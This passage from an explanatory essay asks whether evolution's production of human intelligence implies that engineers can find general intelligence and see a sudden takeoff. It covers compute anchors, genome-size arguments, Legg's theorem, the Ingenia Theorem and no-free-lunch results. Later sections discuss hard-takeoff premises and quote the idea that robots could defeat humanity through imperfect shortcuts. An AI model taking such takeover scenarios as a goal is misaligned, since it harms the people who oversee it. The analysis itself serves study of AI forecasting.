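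That doubt is much weaker for the evolution anchor, because evolution did produce human intelligence. The ceiling could still be wrong if intelligence arose on Earth by unusual luck, or if rerunning evolution would require simulating an environment that takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky's claim that evolution's total is an overestimate is a reason not to use the total to predict a date, but it isn't a reason to reject the total as a ceiling. A limit of 10^41 FLOP would show that the difficulty is bounded even if the real requirement is 10^27, though it would then be almost useless for forecasting.

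In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander finds that AI has advanced mostly through more computation, as Cotra assumed, and that the fundamentally new approach he took Yudkowsky to be predicting has not appeared. Cotra's predicted date now looks about twenty years too late, mainly because she expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year and they became about three times as efficient. At that rate, a given result takes 59,000 times less computation after ten years. This supports Yudkowsky's point that the computation required falls quickly as people learn more, even though they learned it within the approach he distrusted.

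### Why nobody evolves software from scratch

Evolution produced brains through blind search, but when Yampolskiy reviewed evolutionary computation in 2018, he found that nobody had evolved a non-trivial program from scratch without human help. He counted a program as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it.

One of his examples is AI Programmer, a system whose creators reported that it wrote complete software programs. It needed 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi", and about six million for "I love all humans". Yampolskiy also quotes a 2009 review in which Woodward and Bai found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops (a loop is a set of instructions that a program repeats).

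He considers several explanations, including incompetent programmers, simulated worlds that are too simple and an error in Darwin's theory, and settles on the difficulty of the search. The number of possible programs is vast, and small improvements don't lead from one working program to another, because one wrong character can stop a program from running. In the switch panel example, writing code is closer to having a single lamp than to having one on every switch. Programs are also hard to score. Nobody has a formula for how good an operating system is, and asking people to try every candidate would take far too long.

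His evidence is weaker than it looks because the experiments used so little computing power. One of the longest he mentions, by the genetic programming pioneer John Koza, ran for 28.8 days on 1,000 machines. Even if each machine performed a billion operations a second, the total would be about 2.5 × 10^18 operations. Cotra's estimate for evolution is about 4 × 10^22 times larger. We can therefore infer very little from the failure of such experiments about what a full rerun of evolution would do.

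The point about small improvements is more serious, but it applies much more to ordinary code than to brains. A slight change to one connection in a neural network usually changes the behaviour slightly, so a search can progress through small improvements. Engineers who train networks are therefore working on an easier search problem.

Yampolskiy challenged the field to prove him wrong, and predicted that genetic programming would be a product of general AI rather than its cause. Later systems partly support this prediction. In Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best versions go into the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49.

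These systems don't meet his challenge, because people write the tests and usually the starting program, and the language model has learned from a huge amount of human code. The model replaces random mutations, which nearly always break a program, with edits that a programmer might try. Evolutionary search works far better when some intelligence guides it. That is encouraging for engineers, but it doesn't support the idea that blind search needs little computation.

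### Comparison with the largest training runs

By Epoch AI's count in mid-2026, the largest known training run was that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Companies don't always publish these figures, so there may have been larger ones. This is how many times Grok 4's computation a rerun of evolution would take, using the lowest and highest totals from Shulman and Bostrom's inputs:

| Savings over evolution | Lowest total (3 × 10^41 FLOP) | Highest total (4 × 10^51 FLOP) |
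|---|---|---|
| None | 600 trillion | 8 × 10^24 |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 6 billion | 8 × 10^19 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 60,000 | 800 trillion |
| 25 orders of magnitude | Far less than 1 | 0.8 |

Cotra's figure of 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times Grok 4's compute budget. Under the formula E / (p × a), engineers with Grok 4's budget would therefore have to search at least 200 trillion times as efficiently as evolution, even if evolution succeeds on every suitable planet.

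More hardware will not close that gap. Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in a little over twenty years, but the pace cannot last that long. Even at ten trillion operations per joule, a generous figure for today's chips, such a run would use more than ten million times the world's annual energy use.

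Engineers have instead relied on a better search method. Gradient descent, which trains neural networks, calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number in the network would reduce the error. Doing this for every number together takes only about three times as much computation as running the network once, even if there are a trillion of them. Natural selection gets far less information from each trial, because an animal's life affects it only through how many descendants the animal leaves.

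Current AI systems show that engineers can produce a great deal of intelligence with a tiny fraction of evolution's computation. But the factor of 200 trillion doesn't measure how much better gradient descent is than natural selection, because the two did different jobs. Most of the computation in Cotra's total took place in worms that were under little pressure to become clever. Gradient descent started with a network design that engineers had already chosen, after many failed experiments that the figure for Grok 4 leaves out.

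Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so one could try to add the computation that went into producing it. A brain running at 10^15 FLOPS performs about 10^24 operations in 32 years, so 100 billion people, roughly everyone who has ever lived, would have performed about 10^35. That is far more than any training run has used, but only a millionth of Cotra's total for evolution.

Even this leaves out the main thing the models inherit, which is text full of examples of how evolved human brains reason. A network trained on that text can learn habits of thought that evolution had to find without any examples. Engineers are free to use the text, so this doesn't affect whether they can build human-level AI. But it does make the small amount of computation used in training weak evidence that general intelligence is easy to find from scratch.

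## How long is the algorithm that evolution found, and does a short one mean an easy search?

A child inherits most of the evolved design for its brain as DNA, and biologists know how much DNA a person has. Some writers therefore argue that the algorithm behind human intelligence must have a fairly small description length, the number of bits needed to write it down.

### What fits in the genome

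The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each has four possible values, which take two bits to record, so the genome holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts about 10^11 neurons with around a thousand connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10^11 takes 37 bits, so a list of all 10^14 connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck.

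A genome can list every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of the connections between them takes about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold about 200 million. The human genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, so it can only contain rules for wiring it, but such rules can be very short. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size.

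The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used the size of the genome to argue that the brain is less complex than it looks. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he said that the brain is complex, but not vastly so. He later estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes because so much of it is repetitive. He attributed half of that to the brain, or 25 million bytes, which is about a million lines of code.

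Halving the figure is hard to justify. According to *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), over 90% of our genes are active in the development of the brain. Many of those genes presumably do jobs that every cell needs and that engineers can ignore, so 90% is no better an estimate of what engineers would have to reproduce. Genome size is also a poor guide to how much useful design a genome contains, since the marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a person.

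The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses the same limit in a broader argument. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) proposes that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", a compact set of principles, accounts for most of general intelligence. Byrnes bases his forecast of a very sharp takeoff partly on this idea. His main example is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as 100 million repeating units that all run more or less the same learning algorithm. He adds that humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these resembles anything our ancestors did on the savannah. This is better evidence for a compact core than the genome's size, because 750 megabytes could also hold a great many separate tricks.

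### What the genome leaves out

The biologist PZ Myers objects in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain* that the genome is only the data, and that the program is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. One of his examples is RHEB, a protein with a role in the brain. It has only 184 amino acids, but its function depends on its interactions with other proteins, and biologists had to discover those interactions by experiment.

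Kurzweil replied that he had never proposed to work out the brain from its DNA and was answering people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, answered that the information a process starts with doesn't limit how complex it can become if it keeps adding information. Similarly, he argued, the number of transistors in an Intel chip doesn't show that operating systems and computer games are simple.

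Myers is right that the genome does not limit the complexity of an adult brain. In *Comments and General Discussion on “The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity and Size”*, neuroscientists cite the mathematical principle behind the genome argument, which is that an object cannot be more complex than the program and data that define its construction. The data include everything that goes into a brain from outside the genome. The important question for AI is how much of those data engineers would have to supply.

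De Domenico (2025), in *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems*, points out that random variation during development affects the brain's wiring in ways nobody could predict from the genome. *Lost in translation* goes further and infers from the gap in bits that much of the brain's functional architecture must differ from person to person. The gap alone does not prove this, since a short rule can produce identical grids of any size. But if the details do differ, engineers don't need to reproduce them, because nearly everyone still learns to speak and reason.

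More information comes from experience. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) cites an estimate that people add only one or two bits a second to permanent memory. That makes a few billion bits in a long life, less than the genome can hold. Experience does the job of the software in Myers's comparison, and engineers can provide it by training the system. But they may have to choose it carefully, because evolution can drop instructions for anything that development or the environment reliably supplies. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls this developmental compression. A machine that lacks those things might not learn what a child does.

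The cells are a more serious difficulty. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, compare the genome to a compressed description of a picture, and the embryo's cells to the part of a neural network that unpacks the description. Unlike the network, an embryo has to build its own unpacking machinery as it grows. The genome also depends on chemistry that it doesn't encode, much as a cake recipe leaves out what heat does to flour.

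A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but translating it into another language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of an interpreter. To run the genome on a computer, the interpreter would have to simulate the chemistry of living cells, starting from a fertilised egg. Such an interpreter might not be very long, but it would be far too slow to grow a brain on any computer we could build. The genome therefore doesn't strictly prove that a 750-megabyte algorithm for general intelligence could run on feasible hardware. Engineers need rules about neurons and connections rather than molecules. Nobody has written those rules down, but it would be surprising if they were much longer than the DNA that produces them.

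In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested whether short rules can produce a working network. They used a network with about 600,000 connections to recognise handwritten digits. A second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, represented the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, it calculated how strongly to connect them. The large network it generated recognised 94% of new digits before any further training, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. When the "genome" was a thousandth of the size of the large network, the figure was 79%.

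On a harder set of colour photographs, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. The compressed networks started well but did not learn faster afterwards. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) found that heavily compressed networks performed as well as directly trained ones on two other tasks.

So short rules can produce quite capable networks. But Shuvaev and colleagues found their rules by repeatedly training the full-sized network and then fitting the small one to it. Their experiment gives no reason to think that anyone could find such rules with little computation without training the full-sized network too.

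### Instincts or a learning rule?

Zador and Byrnes accept much the same limit but picture the brain very differently. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate. Spiders are born ready to hunt, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Byrnes proposes in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* that more than 90% of the human brain, including the cortex, starts without such innate knowledge and has to learn.

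They could both be largely right, because spiders and mice may depend on instinct much more than people do. The size of the genome cannot settle the matter. If human intelligence needs a large stock of instincts, engineers have to find more than a learning rule. Zador thought in 2019 that only a machine built much like a brain could match human abilities. Since then, AI systems that only loosely resemble brains have matched people at many of the tasks he had in mind, including much of language and reasoning, which weakens his case.

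### Why a short algorithm can be hard to find

A blind search for one particular string of K bits takes up to 2^K trials, as in the example of the panel of switches with a single lamp. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes are 200 million bits, so a blind search through every program of that length would take about 10^60,000,000 trials.

Eric Baum made his rough count of the creatures that have lived on Earth, 10^30 to 10^40, to show that evolution could not have relied on brute force. The table converts his count and some other numbers of trials into the longest string that each could find by blind search:

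| Search | Trials | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's training run, if each trial took one operation | 5 × 10^26 | 89 |
| Every creature on Earth, Baum's lower figure | 10^30 | 100 |
| Every creature on Earth, Baum's higher figure | 10^40 | 133 |
| The higher figure on each of 5 × 10^20 planets | 5 × 10^60 | 202 |
| The higher figure on each of 10^1000 planets | 10^1040 | 3,455 |

At eight bits a letter, 133 bits are barely enough to spell "electromagnetism". Shulman and Bostrom point out that Baum considered only one planet, but counting every rocky planet in the observable universe would add only 69 bits. Odds of 1 in 10^1000, as in Hard Intelligence, correspond to about 3,300 bits of luck, or 415 bytes. That is the length of a short paragraph and less than 0.002% of Kurzweil's estimate.

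These figures could exaggerate the difficulty, because a searcher doesn't need one particular string. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* writes that "we want any solution, not the shortest solution". If one candidate in a thousand works, about a thousand trials will find one, however long the candidates are. For example, a string of random bits has the longest possible description for its length, but anyone can produce one by tossing a coin. Still, brute force would have been enough on Earth only if at least one in 10^40 random designs produced human-level intelligence, which is very hard to believe. Evolution must have had a fairly smooth path of improvements to follow, extraordinary luck, or some of both.

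Even a very long design is easy to find when a series of small improvements leads to it. With 200 million switches and a lamp on each, the simple mutating program would need roughly ten billion steps, which is far fewer than the trillion or so generations that life has gone through.

If the path has gaps, the widest one again matters most. Suppose, generously, that every creature tries a new combination. Evolution could then cross a thousand separate gaps of 80 bits each in about 10^27 trials, well within Baum's count, but a single gap of 500 bits would take about 10^150 trials.

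Engineers can shorten the search by knowing something about the answer. Each yes-or-no question they can settle in advance halves the number of candidates, so their knowledge can also be measured in bits. Hard Intelligence and Baum's higher figure together make 3,455 bits. To bring that search within Grok 4's computing budget, engineers would need about 3,370 bits of the right knowledge if each trial took one operation, and another 40 if each took a trillion. Guessing those bits would be hopeless, but someone who could read them off a living brain could write them down in a few lines.

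Byrnes accepts that a simple idea can take a long time to find. In 2025 he gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. A million-dollar prize had not produced a proof by then, but he did not conclude that a proof must be intricate, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took enormous work to discover. Similarly, one commenter on his essay says that a 30-page guide could explain much of how language models work, but that researchers took many years to get that far. The commenter also thinks the brain looks far more complex than a language model.

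### An easy part and a hard part

*Computation complexity of AGI design* proposes a model in which selection and extraordinary luck both contributed to human intelligence. The model divides human intelligence into an easy module, E, and a hard module, H, which contains most of the complexity. Before H appeared, according to the model, our ancestors had a crude substitute that did a similar job badly and in a narrower range of cases. The essay uses computational complexity theory to argue that H is very hard to find.

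The table gives an upper limit on the size of H if it had to appear all at once. A blind search on 10^1000 planets could find about 3,450 bits, or about 1,700 specific base pairs. A larger H would be even less likely to appear, unless many different versions would have worked.

The essay places H in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, but Zador writes that there is no evidence of any fundamentally new neurobiological principle in the human brain that mice lack. This is only moderate evidence against a recent H, because neuroscientists still disagree about how the cortex works and could have missed such a principle. The objection wouldn't apply to an H that appeared before the human and mouse lineages split.

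If the model is right, engineers should copy H instead of searching for it. They could modify a brain to improve E, or extract H and write a new E around it. Either way, they would have to keep evolution's version of H, since a better one would again be too hard to find. The essay expresses uncertainty about how much intelligence a better E could add. It also says the work would probably need a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, so a small group would be unlikely to get there first.

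Language models are some evidence against the model, because engineers gave them fairly general abilities without copying any part of the brain. A defender could reply that language models learned from text written by people who have H. That may be true, but then engineers can get much of the benefit of H without finding it or even knowing what it is.

### Legg's limit on universal predictors

A mathematical result seems to rule out a short algorithm for general intelligence. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess each next symbol. He counted a program as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. He measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it, and he allowed the predictors unlimited time and data.

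Legg proved that a predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more. The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor and write a program that runs it, then outputs the opposite of each guess.
2. The predictor gets every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong.
3. The new program is only a few instructions longer than the predictor, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor.
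4. A predictor that can learn everything up to complexity n must therefore have a complexity of about n, or this sequence would defeat it.

Giving probabilities instead of definite guesses does not avoid the problem. Legg also extends the result to systems that act to earn rewards, since they have to predict which actions will earn them.

The theorem matters much less for human-level AI, which doesn't have to learn every sequence. A simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, if a random string of a million bits repeats forever, a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly.

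Legg also showed that the sequences that need complex predictors take a very long time to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large. After reading n symbols, it runs every program up to n bits long for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those that match the data so far, and uses the first of them to predict the next symbol. If it cannot learn a sequence, then any program that generates that sequence must, again and again as n grows, take at least 2^n steps to reach the nth symbol. When n is 100, 2^n is already more than 10^30. People cannot predict such sequences either, and an AI could match people at nearly every task without being able to predict them.

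This short predictor is impractical because it could need about 10^60 steps by the hundredth symbol. If computing time is limited, a version of Legg's theorem applies again, because a program that outputs the opposite of a fast predictor's guesses is almost as fast as the predictor. Every fast predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is quick to generate. Human brains must also fail on some such sequences, so the theorem doesn't prevent a machine from matching a human brain.

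Legg also proves that, beyond a complexity he puts at around 1,000 bits, mathematicians cannot show that any particular program learns every sequence up to that complexity, even though such programs exist. He concludes that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Engineers would then lose some of the advantage over evolution that theory gives them, though their choice of experiments could still be more intelligent than random mutation.

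## Does computational complexity theory show that building intelligence is intractable?

Legg's theorem limits how simple a very general predictor can be. Some sceptics argue instead from computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. They claim that no feasible amount of computation could find an algorithm for general intelligence, however short it is. A sound proof of this would mean that engineers can't count on repeating what evolution did.

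### What makes a problem intractable

Larger cases of a problem usually take more steps to solve. Computer scientists call a method efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size n, such as n² or n³. A problem is intractable if no efficient method solves every case of it. The difference soon becomes enormous, even for a computer that performs a billion steps a second:

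| Size n | Time for n² steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 microseconds | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2.5 microseconds | 13 days |
| 100 | 10 microseconds | 40 trillion years |

Many problems that seem intractable are NP-hard. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for solving it could be used to solve every problem in NP efficiently. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient method exists for any NP-hard problem, a conjecture written P ≠ NP.

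*How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who has three crayons and must colour a map so that no two neighbouring areas match. Anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border, but finding a solution may take a very long search. In the example, the child's parent also has a difficult schedule to plan, and can quickly turn the scheduling problem into a map and the coloured map back into a schedule. Computer scientists call this translation a reduction. If colouring were always easy, scheduling would be easy too. Scheduling is NP-hard, so colouring must be as well.

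NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases. Map colouring is NP-hard, but if a map's areas lie in a row and each touches only the next, you can colour it by alternating two colours. The NP-hardness proof therefore doesn't show that any particular map is hard to colour.

### Finding an algorithm and running it

An algorithm can be fast to run but very hard to find, or the reverse. Rich and colleagues examined three theories in which the mind relies on specialised modules or on shortcuts that need little computation. Such a mind makes decisions quickly, but they proved that choosing shortcuts or modules to suit its environment is an intractable problem. They also considered a mind that compares every possible action in every situation it might be in. This mind has a short, fixed description, so evolution could find it easily, but it would take far too long to decide anything.

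An algorithm for general intelligence has to be feasible both to find and to run. Human brains suggest that running one is feasible, so the best-known argument from complexity theory is about how much computation it takes to find one.

### The Ingenia Theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, set out to prove that nobody can feasibly create human-like AI by learning from human data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones not yet invented.

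Dr Ingenia's task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most K bits that behaves like a person slightly more often than random guessing would. The margin can be as small as 1/n^d, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is any fixed number. For example, if every behaviour is a yes or a no, n is 100 and d is 2, a program passes by being right 50.01% of the time. Her method doesn't have to work reliably, as long as its chance of success is not negligible in the same sense.

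The proof is a reduction from a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, efficient program gets every answer right, or no program that short does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to say which. It sounds easy, but van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that it is intractable. Their own proof then runs:

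1. Suppose that some efficient learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, with the questions as situations and the answers as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new questions. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program exists. Otherwise, almost certainly, none does.
5. The method has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance efficiently, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

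They call this result the Ingenia Theorem and conclude from it that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one of its capacities, such as language. In their view, existing AI systems are "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously. They also argue that engineers cannot avoid the problem by building the mind in parts, because an efficient way to build and join the parts would be an efficient way to build the whole.

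The proof allows every candidate program to run efficiently, so the claimed difficulty lies entirely in finding the right one. The proof also applies only to imitating people. AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, plays much better than people do but imitates them poorly. Even if the theorem were sound, an AI could be as capable as people at nearly every task without meeting the theorem's standard, because it could do those tasks in ways no person would.

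### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) finds the error in the second step. The learning method only has to work on human behaviour, but the proof uses data from any source a computer can sample efficiently. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on these other data without contradiction.

The original paper's appendix closes this gap by requiring the method to work "regardless of the distribution", meaning no matter what process generates the examples. But such a method would have to be able to learn every efficiently computable rule, which is far more than human-like AI requires. Computer scientists already accepted that no efficient method can learn them all.

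To show that the proof covers too much, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels of photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image-recognition programs. The same proof would then imply that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but programs have learned to do this well. Guerzhoy also gives the example of learning whether an image is brighter or darker than medium grey on average. This is easy for images of any size, yet the same proof would imply that it is intractable. The second example answers a possible objection to the first, that ImageNet is a fixed collection while intractability is about what happens as problems grow.

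Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. For example, a record of people's chess moves follows the rules of chess. A proof that human behaviour is hard to learn would have to take this structure into account. Guerzhoy compares ignoring it to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of that type are NP-hard, when the puzzle might belong to an easy subtype.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because real engineers have worse data than Dr Ingenia. But in the proof, her method must also cope with data unrelated to people, which makes her task harder than the real one in that respect, so the result is not a lower bound.

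One way to repair the proof would be to argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour must include patterns that nobody can learn from examples. A cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that is very hard to reverse, could produce such a pattern. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use pen and paper, their written steps could become part of the training data and make learning easier. Leaving out those steps could make the problem impossible, but also uninteresting, because a person who sees only the messages from a secret code can't learn to predict them either.

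The rebuttal later appeared in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had also published the theorem. The original authors do not appear to have replied. Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the theorem as an established result without discussing Guerzhoy's objection, and write that the Sun will die before machine learning creates artificial general intelligence. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has suggested that the proof's restriction to data a computer can sample efficiently matters, but this restriction still allows data produced by hash functions.

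Guerzhoy shows that the proof fails for human-like AI, but neither shows nor claims that learning human behaviour is feasible. Van Rooij and colleagues are right that nobody has proved that human-level AI is inevitable. But engineers rarely have proof that a method will work before they try it, and they often succeed anyway.

### Evolution as a counterexample

Evolution produced human brains, which seems to be an obvious counterexample to the claim that no feasible search can find human-level intelligence, but the main text of van Rooij and colleagues' paper doesn't discuss evolution. Rich and colleagues, a group that included three of the same authors, had argued in 2020 that the limits of complexity theory apply to evolution too, because random mutation and selection cannot efficiently solve problems that are intractable for computers. They argued that cultural evolution would not help,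 since it would face the same limits.

Rich and colleagues therefore needed another explanation for how minds that cope with the world could have evolved. They suggested that the world must be somehow "friendly", in that it tends to present solvable tasks, and that it may be friendly to evolution as well as to thinking. They describe this as a direction for research, not yet an explanation. If they are right, engineers live in the same friendly world, and we can infer little about the problem engineers face from a result about the worst possible cases.

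*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) presents a sharper version of the difficulty for sceptics. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. Evolution has produced such organisms, so either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Guerzhoy thinks that anyone forced to choose should doubt P ≠ NP, which he notes is widely believed but unproven.

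The unlikely event would be much like Hard Intelligence. But sceptics can avoid choosing between extraordinary luck and P = NP by accepting that the problem is intractable in general and that evolution faced an easy case of it, like the map whose areas lie in a row. Enough computation can also solve a single case of an intractable problem, and evolution had an enormous number of trials.

Evolution's success is therefore compatible with almost any result about NP-hardness. It matters to engineers whether evolution found intelligence by luck or with the help of structure that they can also use. Complexity theory cannot settle that without a precise description of the problem evolution solved, and nobody has one.

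### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems state that, averaged over all possible problems, no learning method does better than any other on cases it hasn't seen. This can also look like a proof that general intelligence is impossible.

Suppose that a rule gives a yes or a no for every setting of three switches. There are eight settings, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. A learner sees the answers for seven settings and has to predict the eighth. Exactly two rules fit what it has seen, and they disagree about the eighth setting. If all 256 rules are equally likely, the learner will be right half the time on average, whether it follows the patterns it finds, predicts the opposite or guesses at random.

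Human brains also predict no better than a coin flip when averaged over all possible rules. Scientists still make good predictions because the rules that matter to them are not a random sample of all possible ones. For a panel of 100 switches, a complete list of a rule's answers would take 2^100 bits, and almost no rule has a description much shorter than that, so nobody could write a typical rule down.

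A learner does well by making assumptions, called its inductive bias, that suit the problems it meets. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional neural network, a design that looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. This works well on photographs because an edge or a patch of fur looks much the same wherever it appears. The design would not help if someone shuffled the pixels of every photograph into the same random order, even though the images would contain just as much information.

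The theorems rule out a learning method that works equally well in every conceivable world. Engineers therefore must find an inductive bias suited to our world, and Guerzhoy accepts that they might never find one good enough for general AI. But evolution produced one in the human brain, and an algorithm for general intelligence needs to handle only the tasks that people can handle. The theorems also don't rule out a machine that is far better than people at all of those tasks.

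### Could hard problems keep AI near the human level?

Complexity theory could still matter after engineers found an algorithm for intelligence. The writer Ramez Naam has argued that a hard takeoff is "almost certainly wrong" because the difficulty of most interesting problems grows much faster than their size. His main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. On this view, a superhuman AI would face the same limits as people and get only slightly further.

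In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the writer Gwern replies that the argument depends on several doubtful assumptions. One is that an AI would have to solve hard problems exactly. The travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities, is NP-hard. Researchers have still found the shortest route for a case with 85,900 cities, where the number of possible routes has more than 380,000 digits. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length, a difference that would hardly matter to a delivery company.

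An AI could also replace a hard problem with an easier one. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly can follow barcodes on the floor, and a self-driving car can use laser sensors that would only distract a human driver. Gwern gives a more troubling example from computer security. The US National Security Agency often gets around strong encryption without solving the mathematical problem behind it, by stealing keys, tapping cables or planting devices in computers on their way to customers.

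Complexity theory also ignores constant factors, such as how fast a computer is or how well someone wrote its software. Gwern argues that faster hardware, better software and more machines could let an AI solve much larger problems than people can. How much larger depends on how quickly the cost grows. Suppose that someone can just afford to solve a problem of size 100:

| Number of steps | Size solved with 1,000 times the computation | Size solved with 1,000,000 times the computation |
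|---|---|---|
| n² | 3,162 | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2^n | 110 | 120 |

Naam is right about problems like the one in the bottom row. If an AI needs exact answers to the worst cases, even a million times more computation barely helps. The AI would have to rely on approximations or on structure in the particular problem. For some problems, such as breaking a well-designed code by mathematics alone, neither may be available.

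Even a small advantage in solving problems can greatly change the outcome. In 2016 the chess program Komodo was rated about 3358, while Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, had peaked at 2882. The rating formula implies that Komodo would score about 94% against him. If every game had a winner, it would win about 99.8% of five-game matches. The computational difficulty of chess limits both players, but it doesn't keep them evenly matched. Similarly, an investor who earns one percentage point more each year can eventually become far richer than competitors.

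AI also has advantages that don't depend on solving harder problems. A person needs many years to become a world-class Go player, but anyone with the right hardware can copy a trained program in moments. Gwern points out that millions of copies of human-level minds could transform society even if none could solve a problem that people can't.

These replies show that hardness results don't keep AI close to the human level, but they don't show that AI will go far beyond it, because clever approximations may not exist and small advantages don't grow in every setting. Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to show that AI is limited needs a much more detailed analysis that connects computing power to performance on particular tasks and then to economic or military results.

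The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, makes a similar point about P ≠ NP. He writes that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently, because they would only need imperfect shortcuts that are better than the ones people inherited from evolution. Naam also claims that each improvement in AI is harder than the last. This is a more direct objection to a hard takeoff, and it could be true even if none of the problems involved is NP-hard.

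## Would finding the algorithm produce a sudden jump?

Engineers could be certain to find an algorithm for general intelligence and still see no sudden jump when they do. They learned to fly in 1903 and then took most of a century to make aircraft fifteen times as efficient at moving weight. At best, evolution's success tells us that the search can succeed. A hard takeoff also requires ability to rise very steeply near the end of the search or just after it, which takes further premises:

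1. General intelligence has one compact core, so engineers have a single large discovery to make and not thousands of small ones.
2. An incomplete version of the core is of little use, so nobody gets middling ability from it along the way.
3. There is a hardware overhang. Computers already exist that could run the algorithm in huge numbers, or much faster than a brain, as soon as someone finds it.

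The second premise matters more than the first. Suppose general intelligence takes twenty separate innovations, and each one doubles a system's performance. A system with fifteen of them performs at 3% of the final level and a system with nineteen performs at 50%, so most of the gain comes at the end even though every step helps. If each innovation takes a year to find, people have five years to watch performance climb from 3% to 100%. If the last five take a week each, the same climb takes five weeks.

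Without the third premise, even a sudden discovery could have slow effects. If the first human-level system filled the world's largest data centre, its owners would have to wait for more chips before they could run a second.

### Yudkowsky's reasons in 2008

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky relied mainly on AI improving its own design, but he also gave reasons to expect a jump without it. One was a possible threshold between chimpanzees and humans. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, by his figure, and have broadly similar brain anatomy. He thought this might point to "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added".

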